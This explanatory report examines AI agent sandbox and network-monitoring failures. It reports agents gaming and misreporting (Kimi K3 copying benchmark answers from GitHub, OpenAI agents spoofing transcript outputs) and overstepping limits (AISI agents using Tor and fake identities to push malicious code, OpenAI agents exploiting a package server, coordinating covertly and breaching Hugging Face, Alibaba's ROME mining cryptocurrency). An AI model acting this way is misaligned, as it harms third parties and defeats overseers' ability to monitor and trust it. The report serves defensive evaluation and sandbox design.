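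Hiding the reasoning does not always work, however. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged nothing in the commands and results, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. It caught that incident from the reasoning, where the model recognized what it had done. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would apparently have caught both incidents but raised more false alarms. Anthropic says it plans to make the monitor more robust to biased reasoning, and it has added another monitor for incidents like these.

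The monitor most relevant to the open connection is one Anthropic built after the July disclosures. It watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic says the monitor then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An open connection would therefore cause a failed run that somebody has to investigate, but only once an agent had tried to use the connection.

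Anthropic found that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. This is encouraging but expected, since Anthropic built the monitor in response to them. Testing it on known cases cannot show how well it would do on an incident that looks different.

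## An allowlist that let a model fetch the test answers: Kimi K3

In Irregular's environments, the open connection made no visible difference to most runs, but in a case from August 2026, an open connection gave the agent the correct answer. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity startup, was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security ran the test with Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating AI models. Kimi K3 found it could reach GitHub, where developers share code, so it downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solution.

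### What the allowlist let through

Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier had expected the evaluation to prevent outside access. The sandbox blocked most websites but had an allowlist for package maintenance. Paganini (2026) reports in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the list included GitHub, PyPI and the package servers for Debian Linux. The sandbox also blocked incoming connections, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель обійшла захист тестового середовища* (2026), but that does not limit what an agent can reach.

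Kimi K3 used only ordinary commands and didn't exploit a flaw in the filter, which was working as configured. It examined its network settings, noticed that github.com resolved to an address, copied the benchmark's official repository into the sandbox and read the solution from disk.

GitHub is a plausible entry on an allowlist like this because a lot of software installs from there. But as Docker warned, allowing github.com gives access to everything on the site, which in this case included the answer key. If Frontier had installed the packages before the run, the sandbox might not have needed the allowlist.

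Publishing a benchmark's solutions lets users check that its tasks are solvable. The press coverage does not name the benchmark Frontier used, but Inspect Evals' *Cybench* documents a similar one, with 39 capture-the-flag tasks and a "solution" variant that users can run for this check. Users can install the whole Inspect Evals collection from PyPI instead of GitHub. If the PyPI package includes the solution files, taking GitHub off the allowlist would not have been enough to protect Cybench.

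A connection test could easily have missed the opening, because a tester who tried an arbitrary website from inside the sandbox would probably have found it blocked and concluded that the filter worked. To find the opening, the tester had to think about where the answers were and try GitHub.

### Why a correct answer hides the mistake

A capture-the-flag task is easy to score automatically because the agent either submits the correct flag or it doesn't. Cybench's score is the proportion of challenges solved. A flag the agent copied from GitHub is identical to one it found by solving the challenge, so nobody can tell from the score which method it used.

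The Kimi K3 case is the clearest example of a fault that testers have little reason to look for, because the extra allowlist entry made the agent succeed. A tester measuring a model's capability can easily take that success as evidence of it.

Moonshot's experience shows that sandbox faults attract attention when they cause crashes. Its technical report on Kimi K3, published on July 27, says that agents' unexpected actions in early container sandboxes caused several kernel crashes and deadlocks, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article from China's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). Moonshot then moved its agents to small virtual machines, which isolate them more strongly. The technical report also warned that more capable agents explore their environment more aggressively and may try to obtain the reward without doing the task. A virtual machine protects its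 host computer, but it doesn't stop an agent from downloading an answer if the network rules allow it.

The coverage of Frontier's report describes what Kimi K3 did, but not why the researchers investigated. They must have read some record of the run, since the score could not have shown that the model tested the network first or read the solution from disk. Frontier now recommends auditing a run's commands and network traffic instead of trusting the final score.

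The commands are probably more useful here than the network log, because the command that copied the repository includes the repository's name. A network log that lists only hostnames would show a permitted connection to GitHub, just as it would if the agent had installed a tool from there.

### How much a leak can add to a score

Frontier's published remarks concern a model that "didn't solve the task natively at all", and the coverage gives no overall score, so the size of the distortion in this case is unknown. A simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share *s* of a benchmark's tasks, and that it copies the answers to a share *c* of the tasks it can't solve. Its score is then

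*s* + *c*(1 − *s*)

If the model copies half of the answers it could not have found itself, the results are:

| Honest score | Score with the leak | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 45 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The leak raises the weakest model's score the most and halves the gap between the weakest and strongest models. It can also reverse a ranking. A model that solves 20% of tasks itself and copies the answers to 30% of the rest scores 44%, which beats a model that solves 40% without copying.

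Paganini suggests rechecking any suspiciously high score on a hard task. This would catch the extreme cases, but a score of 44% hardly looks suspicious. A separate measurement of the same model helps. Two weeks before Frontier's report, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, had published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. It included ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. According to National Business Daily, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading US model, and at the hardest stage it succeeded in none of the 41 tasks. If it had then scored near the top of a comparable benchmark, that would have been a good reason to read the transcripts.

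An evaluator who finds that a model copied some answers still has to close the leak and rerun those tasks to get the true score. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model solved 20, copied the answers to 24 and failed 56. Counting the copied answers as failures gives 20%, and leaving those tasks out gives 26%. Both could be wrong, because a model that copies at the first opportunity might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried.

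In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues the goal by doing something that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope.

If a benchmark gives every test equal weight, cheating in 12.6% of tests can add at most 12.6 percentage points to the score. The real effect would be smaller, because some attempts fail and some models cheat on tasks they could have solved anyway. AISI's definition also covers cheating that never leaves the sandbox, so the figure doesn't measure network leaks alone.

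Agents could find some of the answers to SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, without network access. SWE-bench gives an agent a real project's code from before the maintainers fixed a particular bug, and asks the agent to fix it. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported that the test environments still contained later versions of the code, which in some cases included the maintainers' fix. An agent could find the fix by searching the project's history on its own disk.

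Blocking every outbound connection would have stopped Kimi K3 from copying the solution, but it would not have fixed SWE-bench, where someone had to delete the later history from the environments. Both leaks have the same effect on a score, and an operator who looks only at the result sees a solved task in either case.

### What "default" means in Inspect

Frontier and AISI disagree about who left GitHub accessible. Frontier says it used Inspect's default sandbox unmodified and did not intentionally enable internet access. In a statement to WIRED quoted by Ticong, an AISI spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that AISI has published detailed guidance.

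Frontier's first account also made the opening sound wider than it was. On August 7, The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model "broke out", and The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that it had reached the open internet. Frontier clarified on August 8 that the opening was the package allowlist and that the sandbox had not provided unrestricted access. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* concludes that egress control and the benchmark's integrity failed, but that the model did not escape. That seems right, since Kimi K3 used a connection the rules permitted.

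The clarification makes Frontier's claim about the default harder to assess, because Inspect has no single network default. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) says that Inspect uses no sandbox unless the user chooses one, and that the configuration it generates for a Docker sandbox restricts internet access. The article appears to be AI-written, so it is weak evidence by itself. Individual benchmarks can also supply their own settings. On METR's platform, which also runs Inspect tasks, the task's sandbox definition sets the network policy, and METR warns users to verify isolation because sandbox providers enforce it differently.

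Cybench differs greatly from the general behaviour. Its Docker sandbox has unrestricted network access, and users must set an option acknowledging the risk before running it. The other documented sandbox uses Kubernetes, which is software for managing containers, and can filter network access by domain.

The documentation contradicts itself about which of the two is the default. A warning near the top says that Cybench now uses Kubernetes by default because of the security implications, but a later heading and the parameter list both give Docker. An earlier version of Inspect Evals' *Cybench* consistently named Kubernetes, "for security reasons", so somebody apparently changed the default and left the old warning in place. A user who read only the warning would expect a sandbox that can filter domains, although the required acknowledgement should alert anyone who gets Docker instead.

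Frontier may not have run Cybench, but the documented options help narrow down what happened. A Docker sandbox with no network could not have reached GitHub, and one with unrestricted access would not have blocked most other websites. Frontier's description fits a sandbox with domain filtering, where someone had listed the permitted hosts.

The dispute therefore depends on who wrote the list. If it came with the benchmark, Frontier could have left every setting alone and still had GitHub open, and the benchmark's maintainers would share the blame. If Frontier or a contractor added it, AISI is right that the tester misconfigured the sandbox. Neither side's public statements settle who wrote it, though Frontier says it gave AISI the details privately.

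AISI reasonably says that users must choose their own network settings, because evaluators need different ones. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI itself deliberately gives agents open internet access in some tests. But Frontier's expectation was also understandable. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says that a model's actions are run in a sandbox to limit the model's access to external systems. A tester who reads this and then finds most websites blocked has some reason to think that the limit is in place.

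### Whether Kimi K3 lacked restraint

Frontier also blames the model. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, told WIRED that Kimi K3 took advantage of the loophole, "suggesting that it doesn't have [the same] internal guardrails" as other models. He told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model".

The run shows that Kimi K3 would take the answer when it could, but it doesn't show that other models would have held back. Frontier would have had to give several models the same task, instructions and allowlist to show that, and the coverage mentions no such comparison. In its own report, Frontier instead warns that any sufficiently capable agent will find a network path to the solution if one exists. AISI's finding that every model it tested attempted to cheat also suggests that Kimi K3 was not unusual.

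The instructions matter as well. Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, told reporters that the result was unsurprising because a model with a goal but no very clear limits may find its own way to the answer. The coverage does not say whether Frontier had told Kimi K3 to stay offline or to avoid published solutions. The model broke a rule if it had been told either, but otherwise its only failing may have been that it didn't understand what the test was for.

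The claim about hacking is weaker still. Kimi K3 read a public file over a permitted connection, and Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, told National Business Daily that the model had shown no attacking behaviour. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI is better evidence of the model's hacking ability. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but on average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US model.

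Frontier has a better argument about open models. In a passage quoted by *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), it points out that Kimi K3 is already available to people with bad intentions, whereas some of the US models in that summer's incidents were unreleased. Moonshot cannot retrain the copies people have already downloaded, so anyone who tests one has to rely on the sandbox and on somebody reading the commands the model ran to get a good score.

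## When network monitoring raised the alarm: AISI, Hugging Face and Alibaba

Kimi K3's download looked like ordinary network traffic, but other agents' activity has looked more unusual. At AISI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, general security monitoring exposed agent behavior that task results had not revealed.

### AISI: permitted access and a Tor connection

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new simulated network for hacking tests with an older one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, in virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems but not from the internet. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI says it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

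On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Its later review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

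The activity had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities to vouch for its code and sent messages and files to real people. AISI had permitted connections to GitHub and the other services involved, so none of this stood out. The agent used Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub, and without those restrictions it might never have triggered the alert.

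Someone outside AISI probably recognised the attack before AISI's own alert. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows a member of the public warning that the proposed change contained malware. The agent then defended the code and used a second account to back itself up. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, which left little time for this exchange to happen afterwards. But the agent was posing as ordinary GitHub users, so the person had no reason to contact AISI.

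AISI attributes the delay to relying on general monitoring, because it had not built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agents needed the internet to download tools, so a monitor built for the evaluation could have applied a much stricter rule and treated creating accounts or messaging strangers as suspicious from the start. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It has since tightened its access rules.

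Reading transcripts would also have worked better here than in Irregular's environments. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, so a reviewer who picked ten finished transcripts at random would have had about a 59% chance of picking at least one from an affected run.

### OpenAI's package server and the attack on Hugging Face

In the July incident that led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox rather than using an opening left by mistake. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the sandbox allowed network access only for installing packages through an internal server, which acted as a proxy and cache for public package registries. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server.

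The agents also misused the server without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents' shared credentials for fetching packages also let them save files. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the server. The credentials do fit the definition of a permissive misconfiguration, since they allowed more than OpenAI intended and packages still installed normally.

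An overly tight network restriction helped start the incident. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its network rules blocked access to them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent looked for a way around the block and tried to get online through the package server. It failed, but left a file on the server.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

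| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents made the package server unavailable, and monitoring raised an alert | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
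| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the package server | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents first reached the internet through the server on May 26, nearly eight weeks before the final shutdown. The strongest early response came when the server stopped working. The two earlier signals were about agents having too much access while the system still worked, and OpenAI didn't stop anything in response to either.

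In July, the responders dealt with the problems they had found. They removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the known route to administrator access and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. But agents could still create folders on the new server, and by July 8 they were using folder names as messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs, and OpenAI agrees that some could have prompted an earlier response. The June alert is the most striking because the monitoring worked and the responders correctly identified the source, including the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of that day why it let the run continue. Perhaps the link to a hacking evaluation made the scanning look expected, much as the legitimate attacks in Irregular's exercises made the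 real ones hard to spot.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had no such context to explain the activity away. Agents got into its production systems early on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort through its security data and detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. The company shut out the remaining agents on July 13, about two days after they got in. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

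When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The July 19 alert came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, so it did not reveal the connection either. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

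In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI's timeline lists no alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. OpenAI would probably have worked out what had happened from the stored files, but not until a week after the intrusion ended.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another

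OpenAI's July statements did not mention the message board, which an outside investigation described in detail in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

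OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that shared one package server. Some agents noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the server's cache. One of them concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. An isolation test that tried to connect one sandbox directly to another would presumably have missed this channel, because the direct connection would have failed.

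The evaluation scores did not reveal the attack. Agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers without solving their tasks, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

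The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On a benchmark this hard, an unusual number of failures would not have looked like a network problem.

### ROME and Alibaba Cloud's firewall

Alibaba's ROME, a model built for programming and other multi-step tasks, caused security alerts during training. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic appeared to be probing internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The ROME team first suspected a conventional problem, such as faulty outbound network rules or an outside attacker.

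The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions responsible. In the most serious example, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone at that address remote access to the machine. The agent also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

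The task instructions did not request these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks. *Let It Flow* notes that the first signal came "not from training curves", the graphs that developers use to follow a model's progress. If an unnecessary connection doesn't affect whether the agent completes its task, it doesn't affect the reward either.

The account of the incident does not include dates, the number of affected runs or a description of the outbound rules, so readers cannot tell how long the activity went on before the first alert. But the connection to the outside address worked, so the network allowed at least one destination that the tasks did not need. The team's first guess, that the outbound rules were faulty, may therefore have been partly right, even though the agent started the traffic.

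As a remedy, the team describes training data that teaches the model to recognise and avoid unsafe actions. This may make a model less likely to use an open connection, but the connection stays open for the next model or an outside attacker.

### Why traffic records are independent evidence

The text an agent writes in its transcript can mislead a monitor, as it did with Mythos 5. A firewall outside the sandbox can record a connection regardless of what the agent believes or writes about it.

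Agents can also change what a transcript shows. Wijk and colleagues found false commands or outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible. They could not rule out having missed subtler alterations.

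OpenAI's technical report says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors used a different record.

The transcripts alone could not show how much was missing, but the investigators could check them against a copy of the messages left on the package server. For a random sample of 100 messages, they looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that many transcripts had small gaps.

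Alibaba's team made a similar comparison using timestamps. This would have been harder at OpenAI, where the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for a run, so investigators had to estimate when each action happened. Recording the time of every command makes it easier to match a firewall alert to the command that caused it.

A record is independent only if the agent cannot access it. By the end of the period, agents had gained administrator access to the package server. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that any agent had altered the message records, but they could not rule it out. According to Axios, agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Depending on what those credentials allow, an agent might be able to interfere with that tool.

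The people reading the records need to be independent too. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face had a different problem when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company used a downloadable model on its own servers instead.

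### Traffic that caused no alarm

The alerts at AISI and Alibaba, and OpenAI's alert in June, all came from traffic that security teams already associate with intruders: Tor, cryptocurrency mining and network scanning. An agent that only reads a web page produces no such traffic.

Where the monitor sits also matters. When OpenAI's agents went online through the package server, a log at the edge of the sandbox would have shown connections to an approved internal machine. The outside destinations would have appeared only in the server's outbound traffic. OpenAI had given the server internet access just to fetch packages, so comparing its outbound requests with a list of package registries could have exposed the problem in May.

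## An empty allowlist that blocked nothing: fail-open and fail-closed design in coding tools

In late 2025, Claude Code users could lose network restrictions they had configured correctly because of a bug in sandbox-runtime, a separate Anthropic library that Claude Code uses to restrict the commands it runs. A policy that named no permitted domains should have blocked all network access, but versions before 0.0.16 did not enforce it, so commands could reach the whole internet.

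The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-66479 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated December 4, 2025, and gives the flaw a severity of 1.8 out of 10.

### How an empty list came to mean no limit

A user may have written a list of permitted domains, left the list empty, or never written one. The library treated the last two cases alike:

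| Allowlist | Intended result | Result before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Names one domain | Only that domain is reachable | Only that domain is reachable |
| Empty | Nothing is reachable | Everything is reachable |
| Never written | Everything is reachable | Everything is reachable |

If the library found no list, it substituted an empty one, so it could no longer distinguish "no destinations allowed" from "no rule set". It then counted the domains on the list to decide whether it needed a filtering proxy. This was reasonable, since a proxy has nothing to do when no domains are allowed. But the library used the same result to decide whether to restrict the network at all. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* describes this as equating an empty list with a disabled network sandbox.

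Since the fix, any network settings turn the restriction on, and the number of domains determines only whether the proxy runs.

Before the fix, a user who deleted the last domain from an allowlist to restrict access further would instead have allowed connections to every domain. A connection test would have caught this only if it was run after the list was empty. An earlier test would have passed, because the filter worked while the list still had a domain on it.

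### Why users saw a working tool

Claude Code contacts its model from outside the sandbox, so it would have kept working even if the block had been real. The flaw would have shown only in commands such as `pip install`, which succeeded when they should have failed. A user who wants no network access may give the agent only work that needs none, and would then see no difference between a working block and a missing one.

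People found the flaw by reading the public code, the kind of inspection Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) credits the GitHub user bendrucker, who raised the problem on November 18, 2025. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found it independently and reported it three days later, after confirming that connections from Claude Code went through when they should have failed.

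Anthropic fixed the library on November 24. The corrected version of Claude Code followed on November 26, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The sandbox had been generally available since October 20, so the exposure lasted 37 days.

### A second flaw, and who was told

In May 2026, Guan disclosed another flaw that could let a connection reach a host the user had not allowed, because the filter and the network layer could parse the same destination differently. The flaw was present for about five and a half months, starting with the sandbox's release. Unlike the first flaw, which left no barrier at all, this one affected a filter that was running and refused ordinary requests to blocked hosts, so ordinary connection tests would probably have passed throughout.

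Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the second flaw before hearing from Guan. The fix appeared in the library's public code on March 27 and in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan's report arrived on April 3, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. Guan had dated the fix to version 2.1.90, but told Lyons (2026, *Even Claude agrees*) that Anthropic's timeline was not in dispute. Guan's complaint was that Anthropic had published no advisory, CVE record or release note about the flaw.

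Guan had made a similar complaint about the first flaw. Anthropic issued a CVE for the library but declined to issue one for Claude Code, explaining that "the root cause is in the library". Claude Code's release notes described the update as a fix to how the proxy looks up names.

Anthropic was right about where the bug was, and the record helps anyone else who builds on the library. But many Claude Code users probably did not know they were using that library. A GitLab scanner checks the libraries a project depends on, which would not normally include the developer's own coding tool. Users who never hear of the flaw have no reason to check old network logs or replace passwords that may have leaked.

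The low severity score probably also reduced the attention the flaw got. Genevois Informatique's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) lists the score's components, which assume an attacker who needs high privileges on the machine and gains only limited information. That seems optimistic for someone who chose an empty allowlist because they did not trust the code the agent would run, since that code could have sent out anything the sandbox let it read.

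Guan told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," because a user without a sandbox knows there is no boundary. The argument holds for users who gave the agent riskier work or left it unattended because they trusted the network limit. For other users it is overstated, since the empty-list flaw affected only the network and the library also restricts access to files.

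### What other tools do with an empty list

Some tools deliberately treat an empty allowlist as no restriction, as Claude Code did by accident. Agent Assembly's *Tool Execution Sandbox* describes a proxy that reads its allowlist from an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. If the variable is empty or missing, the proxy applies no filter. This preserves how the tool worked before it had an allowlist, so existing users can upgrade without losing connections.

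The drawback is that any mistake that leaves the variable unset, such as misspelling its name, also removes the limit. The documentation also shows the same allowlist written as a policy file, but notes that the proxy doesn't yet read that file. An operator who fills in only the file would leave the proxy unfiltered, even if the policy is correct.

Blaxel's *Proxy domains* documents a similar rule for the company's sandboxes, where an empty allowlist permits every domain not on a separate list of forbidden domains. The page calls typos safe because a malformed entry matches only its literal text. This is true of the allowlist, where a typo blocks a site somebody wanted, but a typo in the forbidden list leaves the site it was meant to block reachable, and nobody gets an error.

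In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an empty list has the opposite effect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default. If the user turns on both network access and the filtering proxy, an unset domain list permits no outside destinations. Someone who moves from Codex to Blaxel and leaves the list blank in both goes from no access to nearly full access.

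Codex also has a permissive combination of settings. Its proxy is off by default, and turning on network access without the proxy leaves that access unrestricted. A user who turns on network access and writes a domain list, but forgets to enable the proxy, would apparently get no filtering.

Docker takes a middle course. If a user starts a sandbox in an interactive terminal without having chosen a network preset, Docker's tool asks for one. Under the two stricter presets, it blocks any request that no rule covers and asks the user whether to allow it. But it reuses a preset from an earlier installation without asking, so a user who once chose Open keeps that setting.

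### What happens when the filter cannot run

A correct rule has no effect if the proxy that enforces it is missing. According to *feat(linux-sandbox)*, the description of a change to Codex's Linux sandbox, Codex fails closed when it is supposed to route traffic through the proxy but finds no valid one. Codex also blocks a destination if the name lookup fails or times out.

The agent-sandbox tool, built for shared research computers, lets users choose what happens when the network filter they requested is unavailable. *Network filter*, part of its documentation, describes three settings. With `strict`, the tool does not start. With `stricter`, it switches to a tighter mode if the machine supports one and otherwise does not start. With `open`, the default, it runs with a looser limit or none and prints a prominent warning.

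The tool also tests whether its helper program works, because on some older Linux systems the helper starts but forwards only local traffic, which would cut the agent off from the network entirely. The test takes about 50 milliseconds at start-up. If the helper fails, the tool treats it as missing.

Even so, agent-sandbox can silently ignore a rule. Its `filtered` mode enforces limits on ports, the numbered channels that different kinds of traffic use, but skips rules about hostnames. It reports the skipped rules only if the user has turned on detailed messages. One of them is `*`, which is supposed to block every destination. The same page recommends `*` with a list of exceptions as the way to get default deny, so a user who follows that advice in `filtered` mode can still reach ordinary websites. (Some Kubernetes clusters likewise accept network rules that nothing enforces.)

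Another option is to leave the network open and say so. *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026) records this decision for a tool whose main job is to keep Claude Code away from the user's credentials. It recommends that anyone who needs a filter put one around the whole container.

| Tool | No rule set | Filter missing or broken | Platform lacks a needed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
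| Claude Code, since the fix | Asks the user or a reviewer; refuses under a stricter setting | On Linux, a stopped proxy should leave commands with no route out | Runs without the sandbox, or exits if the user has set `failIfUnavailable` |
| Codex, network and proxy on | Permits no outside destinations | Refuses connections | The sandbox may not work; OpenAI advises using a container for isolation |
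| Agent Assembly | Applies no filter | Not stated | Not stated |
| Blaxel | Permits everything not forbidden | Programs that ignore the proxy go unfiltered, unless a firewall is on | The firewall is unavailable on some infrastructure |
| Docker | Asks for a preset, then follows it | Not stated | Not stated |
| agent-sandbox | Applies a built-in blocklist | Refuses, tightens or opens, as the user chose | The same, but refuses if it cannot tighten |
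| Credential tool, original design | Always open | No filter to fail | No filter to support |

The Claude Code entry for a stopped proxy is inferred from the tool's design. Commands run in a network namespace with no direct link outside, so losing the proxy should cut them off. Blaxel's filtering is weaker by default because it only affects programs that use the proxy. An optional firewall forces all traffic through the proxy, but users can turn it on only when they create the sandbox.

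### The case for failing closed, and for failing open

When a sandbox fails closed, somebody notices and nothing leaks in the meantime, but the failure can block a lot of work. agent-sandbox's documentation calls a session with no network "effectively unusable" because name lookups, pip and git all stop working. An earlier version of the tool switched to that mode by default when its filter was unavailable, but the current version opens the network by default and prints a warning.

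Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access is not always the safe way to fail, using cars and planes as examples. A control that stops responding may endanger a driver more than one that lets in an intruder. A coding tool rarely endangers anyone by stopping, so the argument is much weaker here, although it could apply to an agent that maintains a live service.

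The more serious objection is that people switch off controls that get in their way. Codex has an option, nicknamed `--yolo`, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. When Codex's sandbox cannot run inside a container, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and then giving Codex full access. This is sensible if the user does both, but someone in a hurry may copy the option and skip the container settings, which leaves them with less protection than a partly working sandbox.

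Agents can also react badly to a block. OpenAI's agent with the impossible spreadsheet task looked for a way around its network rules because they were too strict.

Failing open avoids these problems, and it suits a tool whose network limit is an extra. According to the decision record for the credential tool, one reason to leave egress open is that it needs no pass-or-fail check, because Claude would visibly fail on first use if the connection broke. This is correct, but only while open access is the intended state. On June 18, 2026, the developers made a network limit the default. A fault could now remove the limit while Claude continued to work, so the new design needs a pass-or-fail check.

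A fail-open tool can print a warning, but the warning helps only if somebody reads it. During a long unattended run, it may go unread because the task succeeded and nobody opened the log. Because only blocked users complain, a tool's defaults will tend to become more permissive over time.

### Refusing to start, with a clear message

Much of the conflict disappears if the tool checks its controls before the agent starts. If the tool then refuses to run, the user loses a few seconds instead of a half-finished task, and an automated job fails visibly instead of quietly running without a limit. Claude Code does this with `failIfUnavailable`, and agent-sandbox does it with `strict`.

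The error message affects what the user does next. When agent-sandbox finds that its helper does not work, it gives the specific reason instead of a generic "not found". The documentation lists three options: giving the helper the permission it lacks, upgrading the operating system's kernel, or explicitly choosing an open or fully isolated network. If the user chooses an open network, other people can find that choice in the settings.

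Asking for approval at each blocked connection is less disruptive than refusing to start, but people tire of it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as prompts accumulated. Prompts work better when they are rare. OpenAI's setup for its own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and asks only about unfamiliar domains.

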